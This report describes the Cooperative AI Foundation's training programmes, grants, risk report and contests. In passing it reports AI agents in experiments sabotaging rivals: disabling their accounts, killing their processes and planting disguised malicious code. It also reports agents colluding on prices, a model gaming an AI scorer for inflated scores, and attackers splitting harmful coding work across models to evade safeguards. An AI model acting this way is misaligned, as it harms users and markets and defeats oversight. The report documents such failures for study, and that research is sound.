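# The Cooperative AI Foundation's training programmes and its strategy for building a research field

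## The foundation and its reasons for building a research field

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds research on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems cooperate, and fail to cooperate, with one another and with people. The field is small, and CAIF spends part of its money on expanding it. Besides giving research grants, it runs an annual summer school and a fellowship for PhD students. Adding people, money and shared questions to a young field in this way is called field-building. CAIF's case for it starts from the claim that making each AI system safe by itself does not address a whole class of harms.

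*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment that illustrates that claim. Anthropic ran three copies of the same model as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) on a shared server. Each had to translate the server's Python code into another programming language, but the target languages differed, and no agent knew at the start that the others existed. Each job would have been harmless alone, but together they led to what Anthropic called a turf war. Over four hours, the agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

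The setting was artificial, although Anthropic took the idea from behaviour it had seen in real use. Milder problems also occur in everyday tasks. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people who shared things like a computing budget or a food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

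### What counts as cooperative AI

Allan Dafoe and colleagues defined the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. They wanted to keep the scope precise because they feared the term would otherwise expand to cover related areas such as "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI".

CAIF asks PhD applicants to work on problems that involve several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). AI that helps people cooperate is therefore in scope, including tools for collective decision-making that could work for very large populations. Aligning one AI agent with one person is generally out of scope, even though it technically involves two parties. Most work on helping people cooperate to build AI is also excluded. CAIF describes this distinction as "AI for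 cooperation" as opposed to "cooperation for AI", so a study of agreements between AI companies would probably be out of scope.

Within its scope, CAIF strongly prefers work on agents with different objectives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a CAIF report, describes an experiment that would fit this preference poorly. One language model was trained on the American rule of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian rule of yielding to the left. In 40 simulated encounters, the two failed to clear a path 31 times (77.5%), while models without this training failed twice (5%). The experiment shows how agents that are sound individually can cause harm together, but a fellowship applicant who proposed it would be at a disadvantage. The two models share the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through and differ only in habit,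 and CAIF rates work on shared goals lower. It also lists coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of an application that is too narrow.

Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But they think more capable agents may produce worse outcomes in mixed-motive settings, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Anthropic's turf-war experiments support this only in part. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the stronger models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and Anthropic concluded that skill at carrying out tasks does not bring skill at coordination.

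### Origin and funder

Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield, Thore Graepel and three co-authors called for a field of cooperative AI in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. They argued that AI researchers would have to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians, economists and others, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary*. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The Center became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

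The funder's aims fit CAIF's emphasis on conflict. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists reducing existential risks from conflict first among the funder's purposes, with cooperative AI as the example of how. Jesse Clifton, one of the funder's grantmaking officers, is one of CAIF's five trustees. Three others are Dafoe, Hadfield and Graepel, who argued in 2021 that the field should exist and now form a majority on the board of its main dedicated charity. The fifth is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

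### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps that should lead from its activities to its goal. David Norman, then managing director of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), and Lewis Hammond, its research director, outlined one in CAIF's 2024 strategy (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). The outline and CAIF's mission page together give five steps, some in CAIF's own words and some reconstructed.

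1. Too few people work on the subject. CAIF states this outright. Norman and Hammond wrote that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity goes to interactions between AI systems, and that universities, AI companies and governments all pay cooperative AI too little attention.
2. Money, training and meeting places bring in researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. CAIF states the first half: on its mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation counts student support, workshops, prizes and educational tools as ways of supporting research. The second half is a reconstruction from the standard of counterfactual impact that CAIF applies to research.
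3. These researchers find out how to understand and control cooperation among advanced AI systems. CAIF states the aim. It also selects PhD fellows for the research they might do after the degree as well as during it, so it expects part of the return once its funding has stopped.
4. Developers and policymakers use the results. CAIF says that it wants an understanding of cooperation to enter the design of AI agents, and it names governments among those who must pay attention. How a finding gets from a thesis to a product team is a reconstruction.
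5. Advanced AI gains cooperative intelligence, for the benefit of all. This is CAIF's stated mission. By cooperative intelligence it means the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and it adds that a full definition needs more research.

Both training programmes start at the second link. The summer school aims to influence which problems newcomers choose. Its 2026 edition brought 45 early-career researchers and professionals to Toronto, where Hammond taught a framework for setting research priorities and the teams had a workshop on theories of change for their own projects, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026). The fellowship later supports people who already have a proposal and a university place, or expect to have one soon, and continues into the third link. It is therefore more likely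 than the summer school to produce research, but less likely to bring new people into the field, because CAIF asks applicants for a specific interest in multi-agent problems and some of the winners would surely have pursued that interest anyway.

The fourth link is the weakest one for the training programmes. CAIF's most direct policy work does not rely on its trainees. For instance, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and recommends measures such as standard IDs for AI agents and a way to report incidents. Ideas from a summer school or a PhD are most likely to reach developers when former fellows join AI companies, but Norman and Hammond did not describe that route explicitly. CAIF also has little evidence yet for the later links. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) wrote that CAIF's interventions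 typically take years to produce measurable results, so the report focused on activities and the reasons for expecting them to work.

### How CAIF decides what to support

CAIF judges activities by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, as do a growing number of philanthropic funders. Work is important if it is likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, neglected if nobody else is likely to do it, and tractable if the area lends itself to progress. The first two criteria differ from how academics usually judge research. A result that specialists admire can still score low on importance if it does nothing to make AI systems more cooperative. And when several groups are competing to solve the same problem, CAIF sees little reason to fund another, because somebody will solve it anyway.

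The test of neglectedness is based on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If a fellow writes three good papers on collusion between AI agents but would have written two of them on an ordinary university stipend, CAIF's impact is one paper. The foundation gives priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years, or longer, that would have been unlikely without its support.

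This neglect is easing, however. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues described multi-agent risks as "systematically underappreciated and understudied". In June 2026 CAIF announced a fund of up to $10 million for multi-agent safety, the study of harms that arise from interactions among AI agents. Its partners were Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the British government's research agency ARIA. Two months later the Australian Department of Industry published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which includes a chapter on the governance of such systems.

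CAIF argues that others will not do all of the work. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), Hammond wrote that market forces will deal with some of the problems and that others will "fall through the gaps". He pointed to ecosystems in which many different actors deploy agents, whereas most present-day cases involve a team of agents under one actor. This is plausible, because a company has strong commercial reasons to make its own agents work together but much less reason to pay to make their interactions with a competitor's agents safe. Still, a topic can stop being neglected while a student is halfway through a thesis on it, so the test of neglect is harder to apply to a PhD than to a one-year grant.

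### Skills that cut both ways

One objection to building this field is that the skills that let agents cooperate may also help them deceive, coerce or collude. Dafoe and colleagues raised it themselves in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Agents that cooperate well can harm whoever is left out, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. Progress on cooperation may also improve the means of coercion as a by-product. An agent that understands what others believe can use that understanding to find common ground or to lie more convincingly, and the ability to make binding promises also allows it to make binding threats. Cooperation often rests on coercion too, because groups hold together partly by punishing cheats.

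Anthropic has observed the first of these. It placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave them identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents had agreed on price floors by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. One agent had written in the first round, "A price war just burns everyone's margin". Much the same insight ended the turf wars between agents wrecking a shared server, where a truce was welcome, but among sellers it leads to a cartel.

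CAIF's reply is differential progress, which means supporting research that advances cooperative capabilities faster than capabilities that are equally useful for deceiving or disempowering others. Cooperative capabilities are those that raise social welfare across a wide range of environments. The idea seems to have come after the founding, since an early CAIF mission page lists the three tests but doesn't mention differential progress. Because the standard is comparative, a project may carry some risk of misuse and still qualify. For example, a method for reading a rival's intentions would need more scrutiny than a method for detecting collusion, which would pass easily.

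The reply is strongest against harmful by-products, where a funder can at least choose the project with the better balance of benefit and harm. It helps much less where cooperation depends on punishment, because the same capability enables both cooperation and coercion, so nobody can advance one before the other. It also requires someone to judge in advance how people will use a capability. CAIF's mission page gives no scale or threshold for that judgement and refers readers to a seminar on the idea.

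The possibility of collusion led CAIF to change its aim. Norman and Hammond wrote in 2024 that CAIF seeks to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. This aim is quite different from the 2020 definition, which stressed joint welfare, and is harder for researchers to achieve. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, CAIF's research strategist Anderson (2026) wants agents that gain from coordination without secretly colluding and that resist exploitation without escalating every dispute. He thinks researchers are far from knowing how to balance these demands.

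### The rethink of 2026

In spring 2026 CAIF advertised for its first chief executive. The foundation wrote in *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected at its founding. Its activities, its research priorities and "even our foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might therefore need to evolve. The new chief executive would have to set out a theory of change and find a wider range of funders.

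Shorter timelines are most a problem for PhD funding, CAIF's slowest programme. A student who starts a PhD in 2026 will finish around 2030, and by then companies and regulators may have settled many of the rules for how agents deal with each other. CAIF cannot redirect a thesis from one year to the next as it can a five-day summer school, although it lets fellows change their plans as long as they stay within cooperative AI. Still, problems between agents are unlikely to end in 2030, and people with several years of training will be hard to find at short notice.

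CAIF chose Brigit Goebelbecker as its first CEO, and she was due to start in October 2026. She had spent two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, while its staff grew from dozens to hundreds (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Her background is in strategy and public policy rather than AI research, but she has some experience relevant to training, having co-founded and chaired Second Day, a nonprofit that builds talent pipelines into social-impact work. Hadfield, who chairs the trustees, called this the moment for CAIF "to accelerate and scale its efforts". The statement suggests that CAIF is not retreating from field-building, though it doesn't commit the foundation to any particular programme.

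As of 5 December 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's website showed no strategy to replace the one from 2024. The foundation has continued to recruit and is taking applications for its next PhD fellowships until 20 December.

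## How the summer school and the PhD fellowship work

CAIF held its first summer school in London in July 2023 and has run one every year since, always in Britain or North America. For the first three years, the school was an introduction to the field. According to CAIF's *Summer School 2025*, the aim was to give students and early-career professionals "a firm grounding" in cooperative AI, whether they came from computer science or from subjects like sociology and economics. In 2026 CAIF turned the school into an advanced programme for people already working on or studying cooperative AI.

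| Edition | Place and dates | Fee for students and independent researchers | Fee for faculty and other professionals | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, 16–19 July | £249 | £499 | Introductory |
| 2024 | Santa Cruz, California, 19–23 June | $350 | $700 | Introductory |
| 2025 | Marlow, near London, 9–13 July | £250 | £500 | Introductory |
| 2026 | Toronto, 3–7 August | £275 | £550 | Advanced |

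The fee includes a hotel room, breakfasts, lunches and the first night's dinner. Travel is extra and can easily cost more than the fee for someone flying in from another continent. CAIF waives the fee for people whose university or employer won't pay it, if a supervisor or someone in a similar position writes a letter of support. Help with other costs used to be informal. In *Summer School 2024*, CAIF told people who couldn't afford the flights to get in touch. Since 2025 it has offered bursaries for travel, visas and food. It also began sending out decisions earlier, giving people accepted for Marlow three months to arrange a visa, compared with about 40 days for Santa Cruz.

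### From introduction to advanced programme

The entry requirements rose slowly at first. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation expected applicants to have a basic grounding in AI and the mathematics behind it. If too many applied, it would favour those who showed the strongest interest in the field, were in graduate study or relevant work, or came from under-represented backgrounds. By 2025 it judged all applicants on five criteria: potential for impact, motivation, career stage, choice of problems and likely contribution to the group. They had to show an interest in cooperative AI but didn't need to have worked on it.

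For the 2026 summer school, CAIF added a step before the full application. According to CAIF's *Summer School 2026*, people first had to submit a piece of writing on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. It had to be from the past two years, with the applicant as main author or a significant co-author. A thoughtful blog post counted as much as a published paper, but CAIF excluded anything that seemed mostly AI-generated. It then invited some people to apply in full, rejected others, and could offer exceptional candidates a place immediately.

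The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) referred people to its online course if they had nothing to submit. CAIF's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* describes an eight-week programme that takes about five hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion group led by someone who works in the field. Topics range from game theory and mixed-motive settings to ways cooperation research could backfire. Participants need little prior knowledge but should be comfortable reading academic papers. Past participants include an economics PhD student, a software engineer and a freelance journalist.

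The course is a slow way into the school. The first step towards a place at the Toronto school closed on 22 March 2026, and the summer course ran from 6 July to 28 August, so a beginner who took the course could not get into the school before 2027. People who had already worked through the course materials and engaged strongly with them could ask for a direct invitation to apply.

CAIF uses this staged approach because places are limited and it wants to spend its resources well. That makes sense, because the basics are cheap to teach online and recordings of the school's talks are free on YouTube, whereas every place at the school requires a hotel room and a share of the speakers' time. But the approach also has a drawback. After the 2025 school, Norman wrote in CAIF's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* that the field needs social scientists and complex-systems researchers as well as computer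 scientists. A good economist who had never written about AI agents could have gone to the school in Marlow, but would probably have had to take the course before going to the one in Toronto. Some such people will do something else instead.

### What participants do

Talks took up most of the programme in Marlow. More than 65 people attended ten talks, on subjects from the stability of coalitions to the gradual loss of human control over decisions. They also met speakers in small groups, presented posters and voted on each other's statements about the field using Pol.is, an online tool that shows where a group agrees and disagrees. Most agreed that it is better for AI systems to be cautiously cooperative than overly trusting, but they were divided on whether these systems will need explicit rules about when to cooperate.

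The 2025 summer school ended with team projects. Chacon-Chamorro (2025) recalls in *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* that her group used the final session to work out how to measure an agent's truthfulness by the relevant information it leaves out. She found this hard mainly because an agent may omit something for strategic reasons, for safety or by accident.

In Toronto, the projects filled the second half of the week, the number of talks fell from ten to seven, and the group shrank to 45. The teams started with the workshop on theories of change, and Hammond later taught a session on research methods. Participants also red-teamed their ideas, deliberately looking for weak points. Each team finished with a project proposal, which could be theoretical, experimental, a policy idea or a research tool. One proposal concerned how AI systems that are secretly loyal to somebody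 might behave among other agents. Another was to study how well language models can work out a person's preferences when voting on that person's behalf.

The winning proposal was about bargaining between two agents that meet only once and don't know everything about each other. Suppose a seller would accept $40 and a buyer would pay up to $60, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller asks for $70, the buyer walks away, and both lose a deal that would have suited them. Telling the seller the buyer's limit would save this sale, but it would hurt a buyer willing to pay $100, who would be asked for $99 instead of $70. The team asked whether changing what the agents know could produce a "safe Pareto improvement", meaning that neither side ends up worse off than it would have been, however the agents bargain.

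Three of the four winners were already PhD fellows of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Of the seven people CAIF named for poster awards or honourable mentions, four were its PhD fellows and two had just finished a fellowship in Cape Town that it helped to fund. Prizewinners are not a representative sample of 45 people, and people CAIF had already picked for their research were likely to do well. Still, the 2026 school looks much less like a way into the field than the earlier ones did. It gives people already working in the field a week to get criticism of their work and spend time with peers, and leaves most of the recruiting to the online course.

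### Getting a PhD fellowship

The fellowship has always had broad eligibility rules. Students can apply from any country and any department of an accredited university, whether they have started a PhD or plan to start one soon. They don't need a nomination, and they can apply even if they already have other funding. CAIF asks for a CV, a two-page research proposal and answers to a few short questions. It also asked for two reference letters in the first two rounds, but has dropped them for 2027.

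CAIF described a two-stage review for those two rounds. Its staff screened the applications, and those that passed went to a full review, with outside researchers brought in where necessary and a short call in a few cases. Outside review mattered because one of the first 16 fellows was a research engineer at CAIF at the time. Applicants rejected at screening could expect little feedback, while those rejected after the full review were to get at least a couple of sentences.

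Reviewers judge a proposal on its importance, tractability, neglectedness and risk. CAIF also uses the first three criteria for grants. For the fourth, applicants have to consider whether their work could contribute to more dangerous systems and whether they can prevent that. The results should also be relevant to the most advanced AI, including systems that don't exist yet. This counts against studies that depend on the quirks of current models, and against theory whose assumptions are too restrictive to explain much about real systems.

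In its first call, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) also considered applicants' career aspirations and the research they might do after the degree. The later calls omit both and rely on the proposal, experience and skills. Reviewers may well still consider careers, but CAIF's written criteria now put more weight on the project than on the applicant's long-term work.

| | 2025 round | 2026 round | 2027 round |
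|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 177 | 240 | Open until 20 December 2026 |
| Fellows | 16 | 14 | Decisions due by the end of January 2027 |
| Acceptance rate | 9.0% | 5.8% | |
| Living costs | Top-up to $40,000 a year | Top-up to $40,000 a year, for CAIF Scholars only | None |
| Length | Length of the PhD, renewed yearly | Up to three years | One year, with possible extensions |

Sources differ on the number of applications in the first round. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177, but two months later Tilli put it at 150, which would raise the acceptance rate to 10.7%. The higher figure is probably right, because the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the second round's 240 applications were a 35% increase, which fits 177 but not 150.

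The 2026 fellows' projects are examples of the research the fellowship accepts. One fellow will look inside AI models for the circuits that let agents coordinate covertly. Another is building a test environment with "honeypot" agents, which act as bait to see whether other agents will collude. A third is studying how people with different values could reach a consensus before they delegate decisions to very powerful AI.

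Fourteen of the 30 fellows in the first two cohorts were students at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon or Oxford. PhD students at universities like these usually have a stipend already, which affects what the fellowship money can achieve.

### What the fellowship pays for

In the first round, CAIF topped up each fellow's stipend to $40,000 a year, or paid the full amount if they had no stipend. It also covered tuition if nobody else would normally pay it. Fellows who already had $40,000 or more would get no money for living costs but could still benefit from the rest of the programme.

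This rule gives the most money to the people least able to do a PhD without it, so it fits CAIF's test of counterfactual impact well. But a fellow with a $25,000 stipend who won another $10,000 scholarship would be no better off, because CAIF's share would drop from $15,000 to $5,000. The ceiling was also the same in Cape Town and Berkeley, although $40,000 buys much more in Cape Town.

CAIF narrowed the offer in the second round. According to the grants directory Granted AI, which copied the text of the 2026 call, all fellows would get budgets for conferences and computing, invitations to CAIF events and, where possible, early access to the latest AI models. Only "exceptional candidates" would get help with living costs. CAIF later named them CAIF Scholars and said they had ranked in the top 1% of applicants. With 240 applicants, that presumably means two or three people. The most CAIF could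 owe a new cohort in living costs therefore fell from $640,000 a year (16 fellows at $40,000, before tuition) to about $120,000. The real amounts will have been lower in both rounds because of the stipends fellows already had.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* drops living stipends altogether and excludes tuition. Each fellow gets $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity (such as exercise or software), and small equipment grants. CAIF also pays for travel to its own events, including some private ones meant for senior researchers, publicises fellows' work, and offers them opportunities to collaborate with its staff and advisers. If it took 14 fellows again, the two annual budgets would total $106,400, less than three full stipends under the old rule.

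A $40,000 stipend can determine whether somebody does a PhD, but $7,600 almost never will. CAIF now relies on a university or another funder to pay for the degree, and adds travel, computing and contacts. This may change little for a student at a rich American university, because the original top-up would have been small or zero. People who have a PhD place but no funding lose out, and at least four of the 14 fellows chosen for 2026 had not yet begun a PhD. But CAIF can support more students with the same money, and it may influence what they work on after they arrive, when a thesis topic is often still open.

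The one-year term also suits CAIF, which will refresh its research priorities in 2027. The next fellows will start under one set of priorities and may apply for an extension under another. Any extension will also depend on CAIF's funding. This condition would be harsh if fellows relied on the money for living costs, but it is tolerable because the fellowship provides a travel and computing budget.

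### Fellowships run with partners

CAIF also pays for places in programmes that other organisations run. These short, mentored research fellowships suit people who want to try the work before they commit to a PhD. CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes two of them. The first is a cooperative AI track in the fellowship run by PIBBSS, a group that studies the parallels between intelligence in nature and in machines. PIBBSS draws on biology and the social sciences, which computer science departments rarely do. Aron Vallinder, for example, studied when stable norms of cooperation develop in populations of language-model agents that play economic games with each other.

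The second is MATS, a large mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. CAIF spent $34,147 to sponsor two scholars there in 2024–25, or about $17,000 each. Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has over its surroundings. Zora Che studied how well models can judge their own knowledge and predict what other models know. She also became one of CAIF's first PhD fellows. Sponsoring scholars at MATS is a quick way to train one or two people because the programme already exists.

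The largest partnership so far is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme in Cape Town that ended in April 2026. AI Safety South Africa, a local nonprofit, ran it, while CAIF provided funding and research oversight. People at any career stage could apply, including undergraduates. More than 1,000 did, and the ten accepted came from countries including Sudan, India, Brazil and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. They worked with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. Two fellows built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can faithfully represent people in a debate. Another wrote a benchmark that tests whether agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information.

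The organisers budgeted about $20,500 per fellow in *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. Stipends took 46% of that, about $9,400, which matches the $3,000 a month advertised in the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). Accommodation took another 10%, the research managers' salaries 9% and computing 2%. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows because they thought a smaller group would lose much of the benefit of a network. At the time of the appeal they had money for six, mostly from a conditional CAIF pledge of $100,000. If the budget held, the final cohort of ten cost about $205,000, and CAIF's pledge would have covered roughly half.

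The Cape Town fellowship differs from CAIF's own programmes in its location and in offering paid, full-time work to people who may not have a university place. The organisers pitched the city as a cheaper base than Britain or the United States, and as an option for researchers who struggle to get visas for those countries. New PhD fellows will no longer get a living stipend from CAIF, so short fellowships like this one are now the main way its training money pays for newcomers' time.

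The programme also gave CAIF's PhD fellows some practice in supervising. Claude Formanek, from the first cohort, was one of its research managers, and Ratip Emin Berker was an assistant mentor. PIBBSS has since started its own fellowship in Cape Town, with about 20 researchers from November 2026 to February 2027, as described in *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*. Its fellows work on AI safety in general rather than cooperative AI.

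## How training connects with grants, workshops, contests and the 2025 risk report

The summer school and fellowships can teach someone how to do research on cooperative AI, but that person still needs a question other researchers care about, money to pursue it, a way to measure progress, and somewhere to publish and meet people. CAIF helps with these through a risk report, research grants, contests and workshops. Many of the same people are involved in all of them, which makes the field easy for a newcomer to navigate but also gives a fairly small group a lot of influence over what others work on.

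### The risk report as a source of questions

CAIF published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. It has 44 authors from universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and it grew out of discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. For example, two driving models blocked an emergency vehicle because they had learned to yield to opposite sides.

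Conflict here means any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off, so it includes overfishing as well as war. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, language-model agents had to share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even agents using the best models ruined the shared resource in nearly half of the runs.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, typically because it is secret and harms others. In 2017 many German petrol stations began to use software that adjusted prices in response to competitors' behaviour and other data. In markets with two competitors, this raised profit margins by 28%, which suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high.

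A remedy for one failure can cause another, since agents that can talk freely coordinate better but also find it easier to fix prices.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failures:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A buyer can't trust the seller's description of a used car, so a good car goes unsold |
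| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour | A news story loses accuracy as one model after another rewrites it |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Companies keep whichever negotiating agent bluffs best |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Automated trading contributes to a sudden market crash, as in 2010 |
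| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or commit themselves to dangerous threats | An automatic system for retaliation responds to a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Several agents each carry out one harmless step in making a dangerous chemical |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents create new ways to attack | An attacker gives the difficult steps to a capable model and the forbidden ones to a model with weak safeguards |

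In the last example, an experiment on writing vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. When an attacker split the work between a capable model and a weaker one without safeguards, they succeeded 43% of the time. Testing each model alone would have missed most of this danger.

The research directions that follow each failure and risk factor are probably the most useful parts for a new researcher. There are 40, and some could easily become a thesis. For instance, researchers had developed ways for simple simulated agents to encourage each other to cooperate, but in early 2025 nobody had really transferred these methods to language-model agents.

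Some of the report's experiments were also small enough for a student to attempt. In one, Alexander Meinke trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to trick such models. He then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When he told it that another language model would score them, it tried to trick the scorer about 4% of the time, and got scores of 1,000. It never tried this when told that a human would score them. Other case studies came from a 2023 hackathon that CAIF organised with Apart Research, a nonprofit, so even a short event could contribute to the field's research agenda.

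But no one can pursue all 40 directions, so a student has to decide which matter most. Hammond teaches a framework for doing this at the summer school. The report also contains little about the benefits of having many AI agents, as its authors admit. A fellow like Prerna Ravi, who studies how AI can help groups of people deliberate, will find less relevant material in it than someone who studies attacks on agents.

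Jakob Foerster, Michael Wellman, Wolfram Barfuss, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Akbir Khan, who had all received CAIF grants, led five of the 2025 risk report's 13 main sections. Their involvement is unsurprising in such a small field, but it means the report doesn't give applicants an outside judgement of what the field needs.

### Grants, and the labs they help to build

Grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) pay for work too large or too long for a student, and some have helped to build the labs where students train. CAIF gave $500,000 over 2021–2025 to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, under Vincent Conitzer. FOCAL studies the decision theory and game theory that could help advanced AI agents cooperate. It also serves people who don't work there, through workshops, online seminars and programmes for visiting researchers.

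Another early grant, of £166,370, let Foerster's new lab at Oxford hire Schroeder de Witt as its first postdoctoral researcher. Two of the 2026 PhD fellows now study under Foerster. A third, Michelle Si, is supervised at Harvard by Ariel Procaccia and Finale Doshi-Velez, who have each had a CAIF grant. This connects the grants to the training in practice, because PhD students need supervisors who know the subject. The other 11 fellows' profiles show no such link, so the fellowship does not only fund grantees' students.

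Most CAIF grants support a project rather than a lab. Before its 2025 call, CAIF had awarded grants ranging from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. It awarded £657,000 in 2024, enough for four or five grants of median size. Projects can last up to two years, and grants can cover salaries, computing, travel and publication costs.

These grants were difficult for newcomers to win because their proposals had to compete with those of established professors. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) added an early-career track for projects of up to £100,000 and 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. CAIF told applicants in *Research Grants 2025* that reviewers would consider how much a grant would help a promising researcher's career, as well as the project's merits. It mainly expected applicants within two or three years of finishing a PhD, but students and junior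 independent researchers could also qualify.

The track partly filled the gap between the PhD fellowship and a permanent job, and unlike the 2027 PhD fellowship, it could pay a salary. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the first award went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University who already led a working group on AI governance. She received 639,830 Swedish kronor, roughly £50,000, to develop ways of measuring how well AI systems can coerce others. The award makes more sense as a way to bring an experienced social scientist into the field than as early-career support.

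### The joint call of 2026

In June 2026, CAIF announced a joint funding call worth up to $10 million, more than ten times what it awarded in 2024. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory or tightly focused projects, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious ones. Projects last one or two years.

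The Cooperative AI Foundation listed four topics:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, where researchers can compare agents;
- the science of agent networks, including how groups gain new abilities or become unstable;
- agent infrastructure, meaning the systems that handle identity, reputation and commitments between agents;
- oversight and control of large populations of agents after deployment.

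All four concern agents that different people or organisations deploy. This is narrower than the fellowship, which also covers AI tools that help people cooperate. Applicants also had to explain why companies were unlikely to solve the problem for commercial reasons, which is similar to CAIF's test of neglectedness.

The grant terms suit established labs better than newcomers. There is no early-career track, and reviewers consider whether the team has the expertise and capacity for the work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, independent researchers can apply but need a university or nonprofit to manage the money. Grants can pay for PhD students, though, so a new researcher is most likely to benefit by joining a team that wins a grant.

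Applications closed in August. Google DeepMind said in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it expected the partners to announce the winners that autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation had posted no awards on its blog by 26 October, and none of the partners appears to have announced any since.

### From workshops to contests

Researchers began holding cooperative AI workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2020, before the field had much funding. On an early grants page on the workshop's website, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) said it was not yet ready to take applications. In 2023 and 2024, CAIF supported contests at NeurIPS, which gave people a task to work on for months before the event.

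New researchers can also present work at workshops on related subjects. Hammond and colleagues showed an early version of their report at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security. Tilli, who used to manage CAIF's grants, has a paper on the properties agents need for multi-agent safety at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. CAIF lists the paper in the reading for the joint call. Workshops like these usually accept shorter and less finished papers than the main conference, so students can realistically publish there first.

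The 2023 contest used Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for agents that learn by trial and error. CAIF gave $134,175 to a team at MIT to run the contest. The agents had to coordinate, bargain and enforce agreements with unfamiliar partners. A total of 117 teams competed for $10,000 in prizes and made 672 submissions.

### The Concordia contest

The 2024 contest applied the same idea to language models. Concordia is open-source software that simulates social situations in text, rather like a tabletop role-playing game. The agents describe what they want to do, and a game master decides what happens. Each team had to build one agent that could handle many situations, using skills such as keeping promises, negotiating and punishing cheats. These ranged over five settings:

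- friends choose a pub, but each has a favourite and some pubs close unexpectedly;
- fruit merchants haggle over prices;
- workers decide whether to strike, which raises everyone's wages only if enough of them join in;
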